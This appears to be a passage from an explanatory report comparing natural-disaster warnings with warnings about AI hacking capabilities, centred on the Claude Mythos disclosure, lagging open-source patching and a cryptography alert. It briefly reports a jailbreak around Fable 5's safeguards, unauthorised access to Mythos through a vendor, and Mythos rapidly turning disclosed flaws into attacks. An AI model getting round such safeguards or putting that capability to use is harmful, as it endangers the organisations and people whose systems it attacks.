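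Hawaii had nearly six hours between the earthquake and the expected first wave. The earthquake struck at 1:25 pm local time on 29 July. According to *Lesson Learning from Past Tsunami Warning and Response* (Walter, 2025), a tsunami watch followed at 1:33 pm, and Honolulu's emergency operations centre was fully active ten minutes later. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025) issued a warning for the whole state at 2:43 pm. State officials sent government employees home at 2:56 pm. They expected the first wave at 7:17 pm.

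With that much time, people did things they would have skipped in a more urgent emergency. Some went out for petrol and supplies, which added to the traffic just before rush hour (The Asia Business Daily's *Traffic Chaos in Hawaii After Tsunami Warning*). David Sun-Miyashiro was already safe on the 31st floor of a Honolulu apartment building, but he drove off to fetch his father, who would need a lift to the airport later. After an hour he had gone only a few blocks, so he abandoned the car and walked home with his young son (Travel Industry Today's *Inside the Tsunami*).

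Others drove much farther than they needed to. A city official said some people had gone to the back of the Mānoa valley when they only had to get above the freeway (Civil Beat, *Traffic tsunami during evacuation offers lessons for future*, 2025). Her department strongly prefers that people go up inside a tall building if they can, because it keeps cars off the roads.

Even when a warning comes early enough, unnecessary journeys can leave too little time for everyone in danger to escape. Suppose a road out of the danger zone carries 1,500 cars an hour. If 6,000 cars need to leave, the last one gets out after four hours, just within the 274 minutes between Hawaii's warning and the expected wave. If 3,000 drivers who were already safe join them, clearing the road takes six hours, and about 2,150 cars are still in the danger zone when the wave arrives.

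Honolulu's evacuation finished in time, with crews confirming by 7 pm, 17 minutes before the first wave was due, that all roads in the evacuation zones were clear, according to the Hawaii Department of Transportation's *Lessons Learned and Evacuation Takeaways* (2025). No large tsunami came. Jennifer Walter, deputy director of the city's emergency department, called the evacuation a success despite the traffic (Hawaii Public Radio's *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (2026)). Her department's review concluded that it should tell the public more clearly how to evacuate, News From The States (2026) reported. The same traffic would have been disastrous if the tsunami had started nearby.

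### When extra time helps

Extra lead time helps only if it lets people take a better action. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a family in a mobile home.

| Action | Time needed | Chance of dying if a tornado hits the home |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the mobile home | None | 10% |
| Go to a community shelter | 12 minutes | 1% |
| Leave the area | 2 hours | Almost zero |

This family would be no safer with ten minutes' notice than with five. With 15 minutes, they could reach the shelter, which would cut their risk by nine-tenths. An hour would add only a margin for delays, and would do harm if it led them to try to leave the area. With three hours, leaving would become the safest choice.

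Households and institutions need different amounts of time, so the same lead time can be too short for some and longer than others can use. In May 2013, several hospitals around Oklahoma City had enough notice to follow their emergency plans and shelter patients, staff and people who came in from outside. A forecast an hour or two ahead could help a hospital even if it made no difference to a family with a basement.

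The rule compares the time available with the time an action takes, so it applies to any danger that people can prepare for, not only tsunamis and storms. Suppose a company can disconnect a vulnerable program in an hour but needs ten days to install and test a repair. If attackers are expected in two days, an extra day's notice would still not give it enough time for the repair. When thousands of companies need help from the same few specialists, some will wait much longer than the repair takes. Those that can safely disconnect their systems should let the others go first.

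## How much time did the Claude Mythos warning give, and how was it used?

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview gave software makers from three weeks to eight months or more, depending on which event counts as the start of the danger. Companies that could repair and release their own software used the time well. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, fell behind. By November 2026 they had fixed about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

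### April to July 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would get access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Many had already been using the model for several weeks, so they had more notice than the public.

On 22 May, Anthropic reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them. On 2 June, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations, which had been scarce in the first one. The new members joined at least eight weeks after the announcement. The US government may have contributed to the delay, since it reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations (Just Security's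 *Too Dangerous to Deploy*).

Within days, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of comparable ability with safeguards against its use for hacking. On 12 June the government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a newer version of Mythos, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone.

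The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had also asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

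### When did the head start end?

The head start would end when hostile people got a model with similar abilities, but no single event marks that moment.

| Possible end of the head start | Date | Time after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| UK testers find OpenAI's GPT-5.5 close to Mythos | 30 April 2026 | 23 days |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, with safeguards | Early June 2026 | About 2 months |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | About 3 months |
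| Many developers have similar models (Anthropic's forecast) | December 2026 to June 2027 | 8 to 14 months |

GPT-5.5 completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, and Mythos did so in three of ten. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model was better. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) pointed out that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, and cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found flaws just as well, though it needed more help from the user.

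The institute thinks hacking abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of models' general progress in programming and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If so, a developer can end a rival's head start without trying to build a hacking model.

Anthropic had given two estimates of how soon other companies would match Mythos. In April it wrote that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", which is too vague to test. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. That period began only on 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the forecast. GPT-5.5 does not refute it, because the forecast was about many companies and GPT-5.5 came from one. But a company that took the forecast to mean it had six months before any rival caught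 up was mistaken, because GPT-5.5 had caught up a month before the forecast.

Sceptics' argument that the head start was overstated is weaker for exploiting flaws, where Epoch AI estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's model also had safeguards, so criminals couldn't freely use all its capabilities when it was released.

Safeguards and restricted access can fail, however. *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, and that Chinese developers have repeatedly matched leading American models within months, partly by training their own models on the American models' output. If rivals and thieves were closer to having Mythos's capabilities than Anthropic suggested, defenders had less time than they thought, and so had more reason to act quickly on the warning.

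### From suspected flaw to patch

Anthropic used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, separately from its partners' work. The results show how far its warnings about individual flaws had progressed by 22 May. The figures for all severities come from Anthropic's public dashboard, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and by eWeek in *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

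| By 22 May | High or critical severity | All severities |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 6,202 | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 of 1,752 checked | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 (estimate) | 1,596 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 |

Maintainers look after an open-source program, and a patch is an update that repairs a flaw. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 serious findings and rejected only 165 of those. The other 4,450 were still waiting for review, so dividing 75 by 6,202 to get 1.2% would understate how many of the findings were useful.

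The 530 reported flaws also include some that are not among the 1,587 confirmed ones. Some maintainers had asked for findings straight away, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, and 175 of those are among the 530. The severity of these 175 is only Mythos's own estimate. For other flaws, Anthropic used a rating from a security firm or the maintainers where it had one, and reviewers had often rated flaws lower than Mythos did. Another 827 confirmed flaws in this severity range were waiting for Anthropic to report them.

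The clearest measure of the response is therefore the share of reported flaws with a patch, which was 14% for the serious ones. Anthropic expected this share to rise, since its disclosure policy normally gives developers 90 days before details of a flaw become public, and most of that time remained. Anthropic was also probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce that an update repairs a security flaw. But it acknowledged that the low number also reflected a real problem, because its reports were going to people who already had too much to do.

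### The count in November

Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November. By then it included findings from other Claude models.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic was right that the number of patches would rise. The number grew more than sixfold, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

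Many of those reports were recent, so the early ones are a fairer test. Anthropic had made 1,596 reports by 22 May, and the usual 90 days had long passed for all of them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, about 60% of the reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true figure is uncertain because some of the reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, and some patches may not have been counted.

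Anthropic's own reporting was another bottleneck. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the reports sent to maintainers covered flaws they had confirmed. The other 3,225 reports were sent without that outside review. As many as 4,100 confirmed flaws may not have reached maintainers, although some were duplicates or already known. Anthropic says it has held back many confirmed flaws because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

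VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave a lower count of 217 patches, only 15 more than in September, and called the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked this against Anthropic's data and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while maintainers have released repairs for 629 reported flaws. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, but its complaint that flaws are being found faster than they are repaired holds for either count.

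Partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but that total doesn't show how many they repaired. It comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

### Why repairs took so long

Mythos could find flaws much faster than people could verify and fix them. For each flaw, a reviewer had to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it was, check whether a fix already existed and write a report. The maintainers then had to understand the report, design a patch that broke nothing else, and release it.

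Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, according to Anthropic's May figures. The real average was probably longer, because the figure could include only flaws that already had a patch. Mythos had been public for just over six weeks, so the slowest repairs were missing. The same people also have to deal with multiple reports, so a project that can handle one serious flaw every two weeks would need 20 weeks for ten.

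Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Many work on their projects in their spare time, and they were receiving convincing but false reports from other people using AI, according to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026). The Atlantic Council notes that the rate of security reports at curl had doubled in a year. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, Cornelißen writes. That saves the team work, but attackers can read about those flaws before a patch exists.

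Anthropic responded with the scanning service that curl joined, which sends findings to projects without human review. By October, the company had found over 29,000 suspected flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service removes the wait for Anthropic's review but gives maintainers more to check, and Anthropic recommends it only for projects that can already keep up.

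Large organisations have the same problem. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a July survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders. In the survey, 37% said the biggest barrier to making the software they depend on more secure was finding more flaws than they could repair. Only 11% planned to spend money next on finding more flaws.

A patch protects only the people who install it, and organisations have long taken weeks or months to do so. Attackers can study the patch to learn where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council cites a report by Anthropic's security team that Mythos turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. Suppose an attacker builds a working attack one day after a patch is released, and a hospital installs the patch six weeks after its release. The hospital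 is then exposed to the attack for 41 days.

### What Mozilla could do that volunteers couldn't

Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of Firefox while testing Mythos. That is almost three times as many as Anthropic knew had been patched by 22 May across all 281 open-source projects that had received its reports. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla has paid staff, was looking for flaws in its own code, and could put the repairs straight into its next release. Most copies of Firefox then update automatically.

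Companies using Claude Security, a code-scanning tool that Anthropic sells, showed the same advantage, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model. Anthropic explains that the companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on confidential reports from outside. The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were.

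The time budget for a tsunami also applies here. Mozilla, like a household near high ground, could act in the time it had. A volunteer with 20 reports and a full-time job would have run out of time even with several more months. A second maintainer or a finished patch to review would have helped more. Anthropic recognised this need early. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April, and said in June that it would shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them. But the $4 million was small compared with the credits of up to $100 million for using Mythos, which was mostly a way to find more flaws.

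### Did the head start make software safer?

The warning probably helped protect the products that partners repaired, but nobody can yet say how many attacks it prevented. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Project Glasswing had uncovered many flaws but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

VulnCheck doubts that the danger was so great. It tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. According to Just Security, attackers have historically exploited about 5% or 6% of known flaws, which would be 22 to 27 of the 442. The low number could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, that patches arrived in time, or that attackers had not yet got round to flaws that became public only recently. The count also excludes any flaws that criminals found themselves and kept secret,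 which were a large part of what Anthropic had warned about.

Telling these explanations apart would require comparing similar programs that Anthropic scanned early with ones it scanned late. The case is good evidence of where the response stalled, but without that comparison it is weak evidence of how much harm the response prevented.

The Mythos case also can't show how much notice the next jump will give. The 23 days between the Mythos announcement and the test of GPT-5.5 depended on how far one company happened to be ahead of the other, and on when each chose to announce its model. The cryptographic weaknesses also point to a short gap, but two cases are too few to give an average. The Mythos case does show that a developer can create lead time by holding a model back. Restricting a single model after its release is less promising, because GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the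 same minor flaws, was still on sale during the 18 days Fable 5 was offline.

### Weeks for software, years for biology

In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Companies that control important software could use the model itself to find and fix flaws in it before an attack, so a few weeks might have been enough. Defences against a biological weapon take far longer. Governments would have to develop vaccines, stockpile protective equipment, watch for new pathogens and screen orders for synthetic DNA, and they can't do all that after a developer discovers that its model can help design a weapon.

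The patching figures suggest that the software half of this argument is too optimistic. Weeks were enough for Mozilla, but not for many open-source projects or for organisations that install updates late. The contrast with biology still holds, because a defender who can find a software flaw has most of what they need to repair it, and a finished patch costs almost nothing to copy. A model that could design a dangerous virus might also help design a vaccine, but people would still have to test it, manufacture millions of doses and give them to patients.

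Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment takes 18 months to build, and a developer's warning arrives eight months before criminals get a similar model. To finish in time, the government would have to start ten months before the warning. It would be acting on a forecast, as people do under a tornado watch, and the threat might never arrive. The cost-loss rule therefore favours measures that are cheap or useful anyway, such as equipment that would also help in a natural pandemic.

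Openly released models could shorten the notice further. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't take it back. Any protective action that depends on controlling access therefore has to come before the release.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry about how governments react. Early in June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release, and less than two weeks later it imposed its restrictions. A developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model may hesitate to tell the government if it expects a sudden ban in response. Officials would then lose time to prepare for the kind of danger where they need it most. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend building government expertise and standards for testing models in advance, so that officials have more options than a ban or doing nothing.

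## Why do warnings fail to reach those who need them?

Scientists may see a danger in time and still fail to warn the people in its path. Sometimes no channel exists for sending the warning, and sometimes an official waits too long to use one. A mistake in passing on a message can also make people flee a danger that isn't coming. Warnings about AI can fail in the same ways, and they also have to leave out details that could help an attacker.

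### No channel: the Indian Ocean, 2004

An earthquake of magnitude 9.1 struck off Sumatra just before 8 am local time on 26 December 2004. Fifteen minutes later, analysts at the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii told Pacific countries, correctly, that they were not in danger. The Indian Ocean had no warning centre, and the analysts had no agreed contacts in the countries around it. Their first estimate of the magnitude, about 8, was also much too low. About two and a half hours after the earthquake, they learned from internet news reports that a tsunami had killed people in Sri Lanka.

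The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami hit northern Sumatra within about half an hour, so a message from the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii might not have helped there. But the waves took about two hours to reach Sri Lanka and seven to reach Somalia, where about 300 people died. In Kenya, farther down the same coast, officials who had heard the news cleared the beaches, and one person died. The warning was not the only reason for the lower death toll, because the waves were also smaller in Kenya.

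The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami killed over 230,000 people in 14 countries, according to UNDRR's *Handbook on the use of Risk Knowledge for Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2024). No single inquiry covered all 14 countries, but governments agreed that the main gap was the lack of a warning system for the Indian Ocean. In 2005 they decided, through UNESCO, to build one.

### A late decision: Valencia, 2024

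Valencia had forecasts and a modern phone alert system, but officials used it too late. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued a red warning, its highest level, for parts of the province at about 7:30 am. The University of Valencia had already cancelled classes because of the forecast. That afternoon, rain in the hills filled the Poyo ravine, which is usually dry and runs through towns where it had hardly rained that day.

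At 6:43 pm the river authority emailed the emergency services that the flow in the ravine had reached 1,686 cubic metres a second, roughly four times the average flow of the Ebro, one of Spain's largest rivers. The regional government sent its phone alert at 8:11 pm, 88 minutes after the email and more than 12 hours after the red warning. By then water had filled streets and garages in several towns. About 230 people died in the province.

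The judge investigating the deaths concluded in 2025 that the alert was late and gave the wrong advice. It advised people to avoid travelling, but many victims were on ground floors or in garages and needed to go upstairs. The regional government blamed the river authority, which had sent no emails about the ravine for two and a half hours that afternoon. The judge replied that officials had other sources, including the forecasts and emergency calls. She thought the deaths were avoidable, unlike the damage to property.

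### Unused local alerts: Kerr County, 2025

In Kerr County, Texas, the National Weather Service warned people at night, and local officials added almost nothing until after the flood. Forecasters issued a flood watch for the area on the afternoon of Thursday 3 July 2025. According to Mother Jones' *Why Flash Flood Warnings Are Never Enough* (2025), they issued a flash flood warning at 1:14 am on Friday, two hours before the water reached inhabited places on the Guadalupe River such as Camp Mystic, a summer camp for girls. The river then rose 26 feet in 45 minutes. Well over 100 people died in the county.

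Gizmodo's *‘Warning Fatigue’ Might Have Made Texas Floods Deadlier* reports that the county could have sent its own loud alert to every phone in the area but didn't until Sunday. At 4:22 am on Friday, a firefighter asked the dispatcher to use a second system, which sends messages to residents who have signed up. The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. By then the warning had been out for three hours, and the river had been flooding homes for about an hour.

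State legislators questioned the county's leaders at a hearing that month. The emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep, and the sheriff said he first heard of the flood at about 4:20 am. The county judge, who heads the county government, had been out of town. Nobody with the authority to send an alert was awake and watching when the forecasters' warning arrived. Texas has since passed a law to put sirens in flood-prone areas.

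Sirens might have helped. Comfort, a town of about 2,000 people downstream, sounded new ones that day, but it also had more time, so its experience doesn't show how much the sirens helped. One resident who heard them thought she had a couple of hours, until her husband checked the creek and ran back to tell her she had five minutes.

The accounts from Kerr County point more to failures in delivering warnings than to people having received too many before, though some experts partly blamed the deaths on that. Many people got no alert, or got one only after the water had arrived. Martha Murayama's phone woke her, but she assumed the alert was about a missing child and turned it off without reading it. Her neighbour Ramiro Rodriguez slept through his. Both learned of the flood from a family who had fled the river and were banging on doors.

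### Reaching every phone

The loud phone alerts in Spain and the United States use cell broadcast, in which a mobile network transmits one message from every mast in the chosen area rather than messaging each number separately. Every compatible phone within range displays the message with an alarm sound. Nobody has to sign up, and the sender doesn't need to know who is there, so tourists get the alert too.

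Cell broadcast is also much faster than text messaging. A network that could deliver 500 texts a second would take 33 minutes to reach a million phones, and longer if worried people were clogging it with calls. A broadcast reaches them all within seconds, because its speed doesn't depend on the number of phones.

The technology does nothing about a phone that is off, out of range or in another room. Suppose 90% of households have a working phone within range at night, 60% of those wake up, and 80% of those read the message:

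share reached = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 43%

Now add a siren that wakes and informs half of all households. If the two fail independently, the share reached by at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.43) × (1 − 0.5) = 72%

Adding a second warning channel helps more than slightly improving the first. But the failures are often linked, since a storm that cuts the power can disable both the siren and the phone mast. If the same official has to activate both channels, neither will send a warning when that official is absent.

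The United Nations' Early Warnings for All programme aims to extend warnings to everyone on Earth by the end of 2027. UNDRR and the World Meteorological Organization lead it, and the UN's telecommunications agency and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation support it. Its four parts match the four elements in the UN's definition of an early warning system. According to UNDRR's handbook, the benefits of such systems average about ten times their cost, though the ratio varies by hazard and region.

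In 2025, 119 countries, about 60%, reported having an early warning system that covers several hazards, roughly twice as many as in 2015. Countries supply these figures themselves, and a system that exists on paper may not reach a particular village. Spain and the United States have some of the best forecasting in the world, yet people in Valencia and Kerr County got warnings too late or not at all. Tupper and Fearnley's *Disaster early-warning systems are ‘doomed to fail’* describes significant gaps in coverage and judges that the UN and its members are not on track to meet their 2030 goals on disaster risk.

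### Sirens for a tsunami that wasn't coming

On 29 November 2026, Washington State warned its whole coast of a tsunami by mistake. A magnitude 7.4 earthquake had struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands at 7:08 pm Pacific time. Six minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center in Alaska issued a warning that did not include Washington. The centre was still evaluating the danger to other parts of the Pacific coast. Staff at Washington's alert centre then set off all 121 of the state's coastal tsunami sirens.

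The error happened when the warning passed from one organisation to another. The federal centre decides which coasts are in danger, but it doesn't control any sirens. State staff have to read each bulletin, check the level of alert and the area it covers, and sound the sirens only where a full warning applies. At least two people are supposed to read each bulletin together. OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) quotes a state spokesperson as saying that well-meaning staff "saw the warning and activated the sirens before fully understanding the warning". The state is still reviewing whether staff followed the procedure.

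That procedure puts speed first, which makes sense after a great earthquake just offshore, when every minute matters. But a tsunami from Alaska takes much longer to arrive. A state study of a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island found that the first waves would take more than three hours to reach towns on the outer coast. Spending five more minutes on the bulletin would have used less than 3% of that time. Washington could keep its fast rule for nearby earthquakes and require a second check for distant ones.

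The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026) found that Washington had no procedure for telling people that the tsunami sirens were a mistake. Clallam County's emergency managers learned of the alarm when they heard it themselves. They had to get official confirmation that there was no threat before they could reassure anyone. The sheriff's office posted an all-clear online at 8:23 pm, 75 minutes after the earthquake. Another county's 911 centre took more than 900 calls in 90 minutes.

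People who tried to check the alarm found little information. One Ocean Shores resident heard the spoken siren message repeatedly but couldn't understand it, according to KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026). In a real tsunami warning, phones and weather radios would also have sounded. They were silent that night, but residents couldn't tell whether the siren was wrong or the phone alert had failed. Officials in Pacific County also struggled to find information and later explained that "there was never a threat, so there was no information to gather".

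Many people evacuated when the sirens sounded. Traffic out of Ocean Shores came to a standstill, and residents described drivers going the wrong way and fighting over places in the queue. A city councillor in Ilwaco said the mistake had put lives at risk and worried that it had made people trust the sirens less. A quick correction would have taken many of those drivers off the road. It might also have limited any cry-wolf effect, since residents would have heard the correction from the same sirens that sounded the false alarm.

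### The trouble with the "last mile"

The researchers at University College London who object to the term "last mile" would say that these failures began long before the alarms, because the agencies brought the public in too late. Residents could have told them beforehand that riverside cabins have poor phone reception, or that thousands of people have to leave Ocean Shores by the same few roads.

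People who know the signs of a tsunami can escape without receiving a warning. The Indonesian island of Simeulue was too close to the 2004 earthquake for an official warning to arrive in time, but families there had passed down the story of a tsunami in 1907 and its lesson to run for the hills when the sea draws back after an earthquake. Seven of the island's roughly 78,000 people died.

Tupper and Fearnley add that a top-down approach does not work where people distrust the government or the state is weak. Local organisations matter more there, even if they have problems of their own. In Kerr County too, people might have taken a message from local officials more seriously than one from the National Weather Service, according to an emergency management researcher cited by Mother Jones.

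The objection fits Valencia less well. Residents there could have helped plan the evacuation of garages and ground floors, but they couldn't see the rain in the hills, and only officials could send the alert. Local knowledge works best when people can feel or see the danger, as with a strong earthquake. People who depend on a hospital's network can't feel or see that an AI system has learned to break into it, so they need somebody to tell them.

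### Who has to hear an AI warning?

A warning about an AI capability has to reach several groups, and each needs different information. Governments need to know early enough to judge the danger and coordinate a response. Software maintainers need the technical details of a flaw to repair it. Utilities and hospitals usually can't repair the products they buy, so they need to know which of their systems are at risk, what to install or disconnect, and how soon.

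The last group is large and often badly prepared. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, the agency blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations vulnerable to AI that can find long-standing weaknesses.

These organisations have no equivalent of cell broadcast. Suppliers email their customers, and national cyber agencies publish alerts and send them to subscribers. As with the sign-up alerts in Kerr County, those who sign up were probably already paying attention. A small clinic with no security staff may not be on any mailing list.

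Automatic updates come closest to reaching everyone and, unlike a siren, they also carry out the protective action. Someone whose phone installs a fix overnight is protected without hearing the warning. But a hospital has to test an update before installing it on a scanner or ventilator, and a lot of older equipment gets no updates.

### Reporting duties and other channels

California and the European Union now have rules on how soon AI developers must report incidents to the authorities. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers the developers of the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of such models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines in the table. These deadlines all start when the developer learns of the incident.

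| Rule | Incident | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious security breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU code | Other serious harm | 15 days |

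These deadlines would be far too slow for a tsunami and may be too slow for a cyberattack. Anthropic's security team took hours to turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks. A developer that reported a break-in on the fifteenth day would meet California's deadline, but other companies vulnerable to the same method would go two weeks without a warning.

The bigger gap is that the rules mostly cover harm that has already happened or control that has already failed. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability while testing an unreleased model may have no incident to report. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Those summaries could reveal such a discovery, but they are a slow way to deliver an urgent warning. In both places, the report goes to a public authority,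 which then has to decide whether to tell anyone else.

Outside evaluators working within the companies could notice a danger sooner. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations the following month. It can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Publishing a report is not the same as raising an alarm, and a delay that is reasonable for a research paper could be dangerous for a warning.

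After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for incidents that cross borders, according to Axios. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to do. But it depends on each government being willing to admit to the other that something has gone wrong. A government that hears of a danger this way still has to warn its own hospitals.

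### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography are the clearest test so far of how a warning about an AI discovery spreads. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In RSA, for example, anyone can multiply two huge prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the primes from the result. A newer method, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST published replacements, known as post-quantum standards, in 2024.

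The companies told the US government first. Britain's NCSC heard from its American partner through classified channels, and some technology companies received briefings. The public heard last, through many messages sent in a single week.

| Date | Who | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic | AI models have found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new standards |
| 2 December | US National Security Agency (NSA) | Operators of national security systems should speed up the switch immediately |
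| 2 December | NSA and two other US bodies | There is no immediate and widespread threat |
| 3 December | NCSC | The discovery is new and valid, but there is no immediate threat |
| 3 December | NIST | Organisations should speed up, and a tougher timetable will follow |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies found the weaknesses, which don't affect the new standards |

Like the man in Joplin who confused two storms, readers had trouble telling two discoveries apart. Anthropic's research of 30 November concerned the new standards and had no practical use. An attacker would need a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe" to exploit it, writes the computer scientist Steven Bellovin in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). The NSA's warning two days later concerned a different discovery, in cryptography that people use every day,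 but the agency didn't make clear that the two were separate. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, finally did so on 3 December, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

The British confirmation gave people a second source, which many look for before they act. The confirmation was not fully independent, because the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms and referred questions about secrecy to the NSA. But he vouched for the discovery as an expert with no product to sell, and he told the public not to worry about their bank accounts.

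"Speed up immediately" and "no immediate threat" can both be right, because they suit different people. The NSA has to protect secrets for decades, and spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for this danger. If x is the number of years a message must stay secret, y is the number of years until the sender has switched to new cryptography, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old kind, then some messages will be exposed when

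x + y > z

Suppose switching to new cryptography takes two years and the old cryptography lasts another ten. A shopper whose order is sensitive for one year is safe, because 1 + 2 is less than 10. A government file that must stay secret for 75 years is already at risk, as is a medical record that must stay private for 20. No warning can protect messages that spies have already recorded. Bellovin makes the same distinction between short-lived and long-lived secrets when he writes that he doesn't care who reads his Amazon purchases in 75 years.

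Few people got that explanation at the time. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrency prices plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. By the end of the week, a US official had told reporters that nobody needed to hoard food.

The dates in the advice also differed. The NCSC kept its existing deadline of the end of 2030 for organisations to switch their most important systems, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadline was not optional. Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. A hospital manager could reasonably conclude from the first date that there was no hurry, and from the second that the people who knew most were rushing to switch.

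Ordinary users were easier to reach. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse. People whose devices update automatically will get the improvements without doing anything.

### Guessing what the warning left out

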